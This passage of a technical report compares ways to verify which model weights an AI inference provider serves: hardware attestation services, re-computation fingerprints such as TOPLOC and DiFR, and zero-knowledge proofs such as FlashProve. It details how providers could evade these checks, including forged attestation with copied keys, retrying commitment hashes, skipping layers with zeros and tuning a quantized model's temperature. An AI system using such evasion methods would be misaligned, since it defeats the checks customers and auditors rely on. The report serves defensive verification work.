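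Exposure is a weaker deterrent when a government is involved. The Ritual employee notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and may require the recipient to keep the demand secret. The employee suggests that such a letter might force a chip maker to hand over signing keys, but calls this speculative. A regulator outside the United States might still hesitate to rely on Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that would not require trust in a chip maker or cloud company, but the employee expects this to take years.

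## What services in operation attest today

These weaknesses matter only to customers whose provider offers attestation. By September 2026, several companies sold access to AI models on attested hardware. Most gave customers evidence about the software around the weights but little or none about the weights.

The main reason is that these companies set out to protect privacy. A customer with a secret prompt needs to know which programs can read it and whether they log it. The identity of the weights hardly matters for that purpose. Juraj Bednar, a developer who audited the AI company Venice's encrypted service in August 2026, left the weights off his list of problems. He explained in a post on the social network Nostr that a swapped model "gives you worse answers, it does not leak what you typed" (Juraj, 2026).

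That is true of a chatbot whose answers go only to the user. It is less clear for an agent with tools, because a model trained to leak data could copy private text into a web search. Phala, which runs a gateway to models in TEEs, warns in *Trust Boundary* that browser automation and other tools can expose data outside the protected environment. Agent users therefore have a reason to ask about the weights even if they care only about privacy.

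### Tinfoil

Tinfoil is the clearest exception. The CPU's measurement covers a root hash of the weights, and Tinfoil says its attestation establishes that the weights are pinned, as well as that the hardware is genuine and the code auditable. An automatic check runs on each connection, and customers can also retrieve the same evidence later and check it offline.

Rebuilding an open model's disk image to check its root hash took Tinfoil about 4 minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and 13 minutes for Kimi K2 (554 GB). For most outsiders the download is slower, since 554 GB takes at least 74 minutes over a gigabit connection.

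Tinfoil does not describe a signed receipt for individual answers. A customer who needs to show a court which weights produced a particular answer would have good evidence about the server but no signature on the text.

### Phala's receipts

Phala's gateway runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine and forwards requests to various providers' TEEs. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) gives the reason for the gateway: each provider publishes its evidence in a different form, and a customer who uses several providers would have to learn to check every form. The gateway checks the evidence and signs a receipt for each answer.

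According to Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, a receipt records six events:

- the request as the gateway received it
- the route the gateway chose
- the request as the gateway forwarded it
- the result of checking the provider
- the provider's answer
- the answer as the gateway returned it.

The receipt contains hashes of the requests and answers instead of their text. It covers both sides of the gateway, so it shows whether the gateway altered anything.

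The receipt also refers to a list of claims about the provider. Phala's *TCB and Claims* defines three possible statuses for a claim: asserted, refuted and unknown. Each claim also has a source, which separates what the hardware proved from what the provider or the gateway's operator merely stated. Suppose a customer asks for the 140 GB model and finds these claims:

| Claim | Status | What the customer learns |
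|---|---|---|
| `tee_attested` | Asserted | A genuine CPU TEE was at the other end of the gateway's connection |
| `gpu_attested` | Asserted | The provider supplied valid evidence from a confidential GPU |
| `tcb_up_to_date` | Refuted | The machine's firmware or other trusted components are out of date |
| `model_weights_provenance` | Unknown | Nothing about the weights |

The last claim, if asserted, would mean that the weights and their quantization match a reviewed chain of provenance. Phala says this is "not generally proven" and tells customers to treat "unknown" as unproven. The customer in the example therefore has a valid receipt, but the provider's 8-billion-weight model could have written the answer.

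For some providers, even the GPU claim does not show that the GPU belongs to the CPU that received the prompt. With some providers, the gateway verifies the machine that runs the model, but with others it verifies only a router or broker in front of that machine.

Phala's format has a place for evidence about the weights, so a provider that measures them could in principle supply it. Customers would still have to check the receipts themselves, because ordinary client software does not verify them. Phala also does not keep the receipts as a permanent public record. Someone who wants to know which code the gateway runs also needs a list of approved hashes from an independent source. Phala's *Attestation report* includes the address of a source code repository, but the gateway software supplies that address itself, and Phala warns customers not to rely on it for trust.

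### The audit of Venice

Venice's encrypted service depends on other companies' TEEs. Phala operates them for some models and NEAR AI for others, following an integration that NEAR AI (2026) announced in March. What a customer can verify may therefore depend on which model they choose.

Bednar knows the service well because he wrote an open-source program that encrypts prompts for it and checks its attestation. He used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to help verify his results. As Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, explains, the prompts he sent passed through three machines:

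| Machine | What Bednar could verify | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's gateway | Genuine Intel hardware, the measured configuration and the encryption key | Whether anyone can log in, and exactly which program runs |
| Inference router | A hardware report, which he downloaded and checked against Intel's certificates | Whether the report was current |
| GPU server | Only what the machines before it vouch for | The serving software and the weights |

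Verification stopped at the second machine, so the customer has no measurement of the software beyond it that processes the prompt or of the weights used to generate the response.

Bednar also found several faults in the gateway. It runs a development version of its operating system, with remote login switched on. A startup script can install a key that gives its holder full control of the machine, and the attestation report does not show whether it has. Bednar warns that the key's holder could read every prompt. The holder could probably also redirect requests to another model.

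The gateway compiles its program from source code each time it starts, using stored files that the measurement does not cover. The attestation report therefore identifies the source code but not the finished program. A reproducible build would fix this.

The gateway also forwards a prompt when the next machine fails verification. It records the failure in the receipt, but only after sending the prompt. Customers can't demand a stricter rule, because Venice's interface rejects the option. Phala says the gateway refuses such requests at Phala's own address. Both accounts can be true, because Bednar tested the address that Venice's traffic uses.

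This fault harms privacy more than model verification, because a customer who finds a failed check in the receipt can discard the answer but has already sent the prompt.

Bednar concludes that Venice cannot read its customers' prompts, but Phala could if someone has installed a login key or the software on the GPU server keeps logs. He still regards the attestation as much better evidence than a promise not to log.

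Andrew Miller's independent public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests the attestation of such services every day. It had already reported a similar problem in May 2026, when it listed the same kind of development system, with remote login, on servers for Phala's models that customers reach through the RedPill service. A production version without remote login was available, and the operator could have switched to it without changing the application's configuration.

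### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

The Canadian AI developer Cohere launched its encrypted service on September 16, 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that companies were worried at the time about what data AI developers keep. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Each Cohere customer gets a dedicated deployment on Intel or AMD CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, at the same price as the unencrypted version.

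The customer runs a proxy program from Cohere, which checks the attestation and encrypts each request with a key from the attested environment. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways of checking the attestation. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a fresh nonce and evaluates the CPU's evidence itself, with help from Nvidia's service for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service evaluates the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

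The load balancer that distributes requests is not attested, but it handles only encrypted data. It can choose among the attested servers, but an unattested server cannot answer a request because it has no key to read it. This solves part of the routing problem without running the router in a TEE. It does not help if the same policy approves two attested servers that hold different weights.

Cohere's app shows a green shield next to each protected model, with the attestation details behind it. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to treat this display as proof of what served a particular request, because "nothing about the rendered details binds them to your actual connection". The app could show a genuine report from one machine while another machine answers. Customers should rely instead on the proxy's check and the attestation certificate that comes with every response.

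Cohere also explains each field the app displays. The fields cover the CPU, its firmware and debug settings, the startup software, the GPU and its driver, and the policy that the evidence satisfied. None is for the model's weights. If Cohere stores the weights inside the measured file system or an approved software image, the measurements cover them indirectly, but the fields don't show whether it does. A customer who cares about the model's identity should ask Cohere where the weights are stored and which published hash changes when the weights change.

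The certificate sent with each response confirms the policy, CPU, GPU and software, so it is evidence about the environment. It may not bind the text of the question and answer as a full receipt would.

It is also unclear how much of the code is public. Kerner reported at launch that Cohere planned to open the full serving software to auditors, while Cohere's documentation describes the code as already open source and reproducible. Until outsiders rebuild it and get the same measurements, they are relying on Cohere's account of what the hashes mean.

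### Microsoft, Apple and Google

Microsoft's confidential inferencing service may come closer to identifying the model, because it has a public policy that lists approved model versions. However, Bicakci describes the service only briefly and at second hand, so it is unclear whether the server checks a hash of the weights against the policy or only a version name, which a provider could attach to any file.

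Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for the models on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* contrasts cloud services with the company's own devices, whose hardware and software researchers can inspect, and gives the goal of bringing their security to the cloud.

Apple lets researchers examine Private Cloud Compute's software in unusual detail. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can download the programs in each release, check the transparency log for consistency, and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. They can also modify the software and send prompts to demonstration models. However, tests with a demonstration model don't identify the weights that answer a user's request.

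Apple also uses conventional auditors. Its *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, for the period from May 2025 to April 2026, and Ernst & Young issued the accompanying report. Such an audit can address how a company handles its machines, which no attestation report covers, but outsiders have to trust the auditor.

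Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips and in its own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* describes an expansion to Google Cloud. There, Apple supplies the service and Google has custody of the servers.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. Its attestation system is proprietary, so an outsider probably could not verify it with only the standard tools for checking Intel, AMD and Nvidia reports.

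### The largest developers' endpoints

Most people who use a leading model through an API get no hardware evidence. Ansari studied the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none offered TEE-backed inference through its standard API.

Google rents out confidential virtual machines, but its Vertex AI endpoints for Gemini and other companies' models don't expose a TEE to customers. Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves but doesn't expose them in Bedrock, its service for AI models. Customers of either company can therefore build an attested server for an open model, but they can't get the same evidence when they call a closed model through these services.

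Anthropic and OpenAI have not documented a confidential inference service. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic explains how to design one, but does not show that any public Claude endpoint runs that way.

Ansari rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists and integrating it would take roughly two to three years. He attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions. His assessment seems right for a model that fits on one server with Nvidia GPUs. It may be optimistic for developers that use several kinds of chip and spread a model over many servers, since nobody has published speed tests of those setups in confidential mode.

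Ansari is more pessimistic about certifying the input, weights and TEE behind every answer, which he puts in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research and development. That estimate looks too long for an ordinary single-server deployment, because Phala's receipts suggest that signing each answer is the easy part, and Laminator and PAL\*M have shown in prototypes how to include the weights. Ansari based his ratings on four large companies and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

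The closest thing to attestation these companies offer is a signature on hidden reasoning. When a customer sends Claude's earlier reasoning back to Anthropic, the signature lets Anthropic's servers confirm that Claude wrote it. Google has a similar feature for Gemini. These signatures protect a conversation against tampering, but they give an outsider no independent evidence about the weights.

The services compare as follows:

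| Service | Hardware | Weights measured? | Router attested? | Receipt with each answer? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | AMD CPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Yes | Yes | None described | Anyone, if the model is open |
| Phala's gateway | Intel CPU; varies by provider behind it | Not in general | Yes | Yes | Customers with verifying software |
| Venice's encrypted service, as Bednar tested it | Intel CPUs, Nvidia GPUs | No | Yes, with faults | Yes | Customers with verifying software |
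| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Intel or AMD CPUs, Nvidia GPUs | No field for them | No, but it can't read requests | Certificate for the environment | Customers, through the proxy |
| Microsoft's confidential inferencing | Intel CPU, according to Bicakci | Policy specifies a model version | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone can read the policy |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, expanding to Google Cloud | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers can inspect the software |
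| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD CPUs, Google TPUs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standard interfaces of the four companies in Ansari's study | No TEE exposed | No | No | No | Only the provider |

### Faults that recur

Miller's dashboard runs automatic tests on these services but has no column for the weights. On May 13, 2026, it listed 22 entries from four services, and only one entry passed every automatic test that applied to it. Seven entries produced errors or had no attestation available. The dashboard rated Tinfoil well because of a manual audit, even though the automatic tests recorded no passes for Tinfoil that day.

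The dashboard also describes a model substitution in a live service. On May 5, a program connected to NEAR AI requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and got Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a different company's model. The program detected the substitution by comparing the name of the model being served with the name it had requested. Nobody had disguised the substitution, and it may have been an ordinary routing change. A provider that wanted to cheat would have kept the name DeepSeek, and only evidence about the weights or a test of the outputs could have exposed the substitution.

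Another common fault is a check that looks complete but skips a step. NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved software, so it accepted any up-to-date Intel TDX machine, whatever it was running. Phala's verification tool read the signed verdicts of Nvidia's and Intel's services without checking the signatures, and the dashboard inherited this flaw. Chutes, another provider of models in TEEs, tells customers in *Private inference* not to call evidence an attestation just because their software could read it.

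Meta made a similar mistake in the system that WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI in AMD TEEs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the attestation report originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the customer's app, so the app could not distinguish a fresh report from an old one. Bednar found a related problem at the second machine in Venice's chain. The gateway doesn't publish the random number it sent, so customers can't confirm that the report is new.

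The WhatsApp app also could not reliably check whether the server's firmware had the latest security fixes. Old AMD firmware has known flaws that let attackers extract keys, and an attacker who controlled the firmware could make it report a false version. Meta now takes the version from a certificate that AMD signs, and the app rejects any version below a minimum.

Customers can avoid some of these mistakes with independent software. Teep, an open-source program that runs on the customer's machine, checks several of these services, including Venice, NEAR AI, Chutes and Phala. It lists what each one currently proves and blocks any request to a provider that fails its checks.

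### What the running services can show

Tinfoil's service is good evidence that a provider can attest the weights of large open models without modifying its inference software. Phala's service shows that a gateway can sign a receipt for every answer. Most of the faults auditors found were in configuration and in checking software, which operators can fix without new hardware.

These services are much weaker evidence about a provider determined to cheat, because their operators sell verification and have invited outsiders to inspect their systems. The absence of reported fraud is not very reassuring either. Few customers check the attestation evidence, and most of it doesn't cover the weights, so a careful substitution could have gone unnoticed.

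Services in operation today do not show how attestation would work at the largest scale. Loading a 554 GB model with a verified hash is easier than keeping thousands of servers with several kinds of chip consistent through frequent updates. A more demanding trial would give a hostile team control of a provider's servers and have it try to serve a cheaper model to customers whose software checks every connection.

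## Proofs and re-computation without trusted hardware

A provider with a copied hardware key can pass any check of an attestation report, whatever model it runs. Mathematical checks avoid this weakness because they test the numbers the model computed. The verifier can re-compute some answers with its own copy of the weights or ask the provider for a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the weights hidden.

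### Repeating an answer

Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it. During generation, the GPU reads the weights from memory again for every token. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, the way a server reads a prompt (prefill). According to *DiFR*, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. A verifier that checks 1% of the answers therefore needs about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing the provider uses to generate text.

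Machines running the same model can round differently, so the verifier can't always expect identical numbers. If both sides use the same chips and software that always adds in the same order, checking that the numbers are equal is enough. Otherwise, the verifier has to determine whether a difference comes from harmless rounding or from a different model.

### Fingerprints of internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) solves this by comparing only the values that rounding affects least. For each token, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces a list of 4,096 values, from which the model computes the next token's probabilities. The small values are the least reliable because they are often the difference between two large numbers. Suppose a layer computes 100.4 − 100.3 = 0.1. If rounding turns 100.4 into 100.5, it changes that number by only 0.1% but doubles the difference. *TOPLOC*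 therefore uses only the 128 largest values, and it records them just once every 32 tokens.

Storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes. TOPLOC saves space by treating each position and its value as a point and storing a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if position 3 has the value 9 and position 5 has the value 13, both points lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so the provider can send just 2 and 3. The real polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each and uses modular integer arithmetic, which avoids new rounding errors. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full lists for 32 tokens.

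The verifier runs the prefill, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. Computers store a number such as 6.5 as 1.625 × 2², so the verifier compares the polynomial's results with its own values by exponent (here 2) and then by fraction (1.625). It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the fractions differ too much where the exponents agree.

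| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention step | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Another model | At least 125 |

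Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests, but this result is less impressive because they chose the thresholds from the error statistics of the same experiments. They expect small changes to a prompt and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on untrusted computers and using TOPLOC to check their work. Validators can check a random selection of batches, up to 100 times faster than the computers generate them. The project pays for valid batches and penalizes invalid ones. If cheating on a batch saves $1 and each batch has a 1% chance of being checked, a penalty of more than about $100 makes cheating unprofitable, provided that a check always detects it.

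Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can have a small model write the answer, run the large model over the finished text once, and submit the genuine fingerprint from that run. The fingerprint shows that the large model processed the text, but not that the large model generated it. The provider still saves money because prefill is cheaper than generation.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

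*DiFR* closes this loophole by also checking how the provider chose each token. In a common sampling method, the software scores each possible token, adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the noise. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should almost always pick the same token.

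When they don't, the verifier measures the gap

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

where v is the verifier's token, p is the provider's, ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. Suppose T is 1 and the verifier gets scores of 3.0 for "blue" and 2.6 for "gray", with noise of 0.2 and 0.7. The totals are 3.2 and 3.3, so the verifier picks "gray". If the provider's answer has "blue", the gap is only 0.1, and a rounding difference could explain it. If the answer has "green", with a total of 0.6, the gap is 2.7. A test that doesn't know the seed would accept "blue" and "gray" equally, which gives a dishonest provider more room.

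On honest machines, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted machines. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones almost perfectly. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The researchers also tried to evade the test by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its tokens were, on average, as likely under the original model as that model's own. A simpler test based on that average then did little better than chance, but the test with the shared seed still worked.

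A second method in *DiFR* compares internal values, as TOPLOC does, but compresses them with a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This roughly preserves the distance between two lists of values while shrinking thousands of numbers to as few as two. The method detected 4-bit weights using two to four tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. But it shares TOPLOC's loophole, since it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

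The verifier still has to decide which differences are acceptable. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used inference program differed from another about as much as an 8-bit attention cache did, and the researchers left it out of the honest group in their main results. Even with that program excluded, the basic test could not detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 once it allowed for different GPUs.

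### Open weights and closed weights

Re-computation suits open models well. Anyone with a large enough machine can send a host requests at temperature 0, which needs no seed, and replay the answers on a local copy of the model. This uses far more of the information in each answer than purely statistical tests of the text do.

Customers of a closed model can't re-compute its answers themselves. The developer could give an auditor the weights, the hidden text and the seeds, but the auditor would also need real requests to check. If the developer chose them, it could leave out the ones that a cheaper model answered. To avoid this, the auditor could send requests from ordinary customer accounts and ask for the matching records, or check answers that customers forward. The public would have to trust the auditor, and the developer would have to let its weights leave its servers or let the auditor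 work there.

### How a proof avoids repeating the work

Someone can check a large calculation without redoing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, so suppose a provider claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = C = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say r = (1, 2). It computes Br = (17, 23), then A(Br) = (63, 143), and finally Cr = (63, 143). The two results match. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. The provider must state C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

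For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the full product takes about 550 billion multiplications and this check about 200 million. The check reveals the weights, however. A zero-knowledge proof uses random checks in a similar way but hides the numbers. It has three stages:

- Commitment: once for each model version, the provider publishes a short value computed from the weights and secret random numbers, much like the salted hash of a hidden prompt.
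- Proof: for each answer, the provider also commits to the intermediate results. It then receives random challenges, which usually come from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, and responds with combinations of the hidden numbers, masked by random ones.
- Verification: the verifier checks that the responses fit the request, the answer and the commitment. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

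Allen and colleagues note that people often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", although a proof can be short without hiding anything.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the output came from the committed weights, which may be worthless. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the committed weights are the advertised size but contain so many zeros or simple patterns that running the model takes little computation. As with a root hash, someone the customers trust has to examine the weights first.

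### From zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system for proving the output of large language models. According to *DiFR*, a proof for LLaMA-2-13B took 803 seconds, after 986 seconds for the commitment. Ong and colleagues multiplied such figures by 2,000 tokens and concluded that a single long answer would take weeks. That seems far too pessimistic. *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, gives zkLLM's cost as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. At that rate, 803 seconds is enough for about 2,000 tokens, so the original measurement apparently covered a whole text.

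The same unit allows a rough comparison for 1,000 tokens from a model with 70 billion weights, assuming that proving time grows in proportion to the model's size:

| System | Time per weight and token | Estimated time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 30.2 ps | 35 minutes |
| *Sable* (2026) | 0.48 to 0.75 ps | 34 to 53 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 ps | 39 seconds |

Part of the improvement comes from faster GPUs. *Sable* also does not hide the weights yet, so its figures exclude the overhead of hiding them. FlashProve hides the weights and has proved the output of a 400-billion-weight model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

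Proving an answer with FlashProve still takes far longer than running the model. Song cites a proving time 71 to 93 times as long as prefill on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Since generation takes three to five times as long as prefill, proving an answer that is mostly generated text would take roughly 14 to 31 times as long as generating it. A provider that proved every answer would need much more hardware.

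Accepting weaker guarantees can make proving and checking much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only those along a selected path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. The faster protocol relies on cryptographic assumptions and on being able to distinguish honest runs from dishonest ones by their internal values. It also reveals the weights along the path, so each check would leak a small part of a closed model.

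### Exact proofs of inexact arithmetic

The matrix check above works because whole numbers add up to exactly the same result in any order. Servers use floating-point numbers and round at every step, so the result can depend on the order. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

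Proof systems such as FlashProve convert the model to whole numbers and prove the output of this converted version. The customer, however, gets an answer from the original floating-point version. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and when they do, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. Song cites one system whose converted model agreed with the original on only about 85% of tokens.

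The provider could give customers the converted model's answers, but it would then have to give up its fast inference software or accept different outputs. Skipping the proof when the two versions give different answers is a security risk, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden values. An attacker who sends enough requests can learn something about those values from the failures.

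### FlashProve-Next

*FlashProve-Next*, a preprint dated November 2026 by a single independent researcher, Song, proposes a way to prove what a floating-point server actually computed. No outside reviewers have confirmed its claims, and Song ran the tests himself.

The provider first commits to the weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. While the model answers, the server records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. Afterward, the provider commits to this record, and a random challenge selects some blocks. For each selected block, the proof computes the expected output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within the error that rounding could cause. Because each check starts from the input the server recorded, rounding errors don't accumulate from block to block.

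If a fraction f of the blocks is wrong, k random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 10% of blocks are wrong, the probability that 20 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only 1% are wrong, the probability falls to about 18%.

A dishonest provider can improve its odds of escaping detection by retrying when the challenge is a hash of its own commitment. If a wrong block is selected for checking, the provider changes a secret random number in the commitment, which produces a new hash and a new selection. With a 12% chance of escaping each time, it needs about eight attempts on average. Song therefore assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and uses 105 checks in each of three groups, which cover the computation for the input, the computation for the generated text and the choice of tokens. If half of a group is wrong, the chance of escaping is 2⁻¹⁰⁵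 per attempt and about 2⁻⁴¹ over 2⁶⁴ attempts.

The guarantee does not apply below the default thresholds of one half. Non-compliant computation can therefore make up just under half of the committed cost, and just under half of the generated tokens can break the sampling rule. The checks may catch smaller violations, but not reliably. If 10% of a group is wrong, 105 checks miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider that only has to compute new hashes can make that many attempts quickly. Lowering the thresholds to 10% requires 2,073 checks instead of 315 and increases the proof's overhead to about 6.6 times its original level.

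Alternatively, the customer or an auditor can supply the random seed after the provider has committed, so the provider can't privately try out different selections. This mode uses 153 checks. The verifier must save the commitment before revealing the seed.

Checking each block separately creates another weakness. Any matrix times zero is zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros as its input and output, and pass the check. In one test, skipping every other layer saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% was counted as wrong. To prevent this, Song counts a block as wrong if any of the blocks shortly before it is wrong. He estimates that a more elaborate version of the trick could still avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, with only about 4% counted as wrong. He leaves this attack out of the guarantee because he considers it exotic, and he has not measured how much it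 would damage the answers.

In the seeded mode, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450.2 seconds of GPU time, or about 570 seconds with preparation. Generating the answer took 5.5 seconds. The proof was 8 MiB, and a CPU verified it in about 11 seconds. Proving thus took roughly 100 times as long as generating the answer, and the ratio may be higher on a server that handles many requests at once, since it spends less GPU time on each answer. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which by his figures would still roughly double the total computation.

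In another test, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 forgeries, including one with 4-bit weights and one with an altered system prompt. However, Song has not finished proving that the faster version of the system keeps the weights secret. His largest proof of a full answer used a model with 4 billion weights and only six checks. A test with a 30-billion-weight model revealed the weights it checked and did not link the computation to the answer.

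### Comparison with hardware attestation

| | Re-computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the verifier trusts | Its own machine and its copy of the weights | Cryptographic assumptions and the verification software | Chip makers, firmware authors and whoever has custody of the machines |
| Computing cost | One prefill for each answer checked | Tens of times the cost of the answer, or more | A single-digit percentage on well-tuned servers |
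| Who sees the weights | The verifier | Only the provider | Only the provider, if the TEE holds |
| Hidden prompts | The verifier needs a copy | Covered by FlashProve-Next, but not by FlashProve | Covered if the measured configuration or receipt includes them |
| Routing | Covered for the answers checked | Covered for every answer with a proof | Needs an attested router, or evidence for each answer |

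If the customer rejects every answer that comes without a proof, it does not matter where the provider routes the request. The same is true of receipts signed inside a TEE. If the provider proves only a sample of its answers, it must commit to every answer before learning which ones it has to prove.

Song argues against TEEs because they require trusting the chip vendor and do not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The objection about trust is sound, but the objection about hardware is weaker for now, because his own method needs reliable limits on each chip's rounding errors, which he has not established for TPUs or Trainium either.

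A proof doesn't hide a customer's prompts from the provider, so customers who also want privacy still need a TEE or something equivalent.

For open models, re-computation is the best choice for most outsiders, since it needs little or no cooperation from the host and reveals nothing that isn't already public. For closed models, attestation is the only one of the three methods that a provider could afford to apply to every answer today. An auditor with access to the weights could also re-compute a small random sample of answers, which would expose a provider that had forged its attestation reports with a stolen key. Proofs could eventually provide the same check without giving anyone access to the weights, but first someone has to demonstrate one for a full answer from a large floating-point model, and other researchers have to try to break it.
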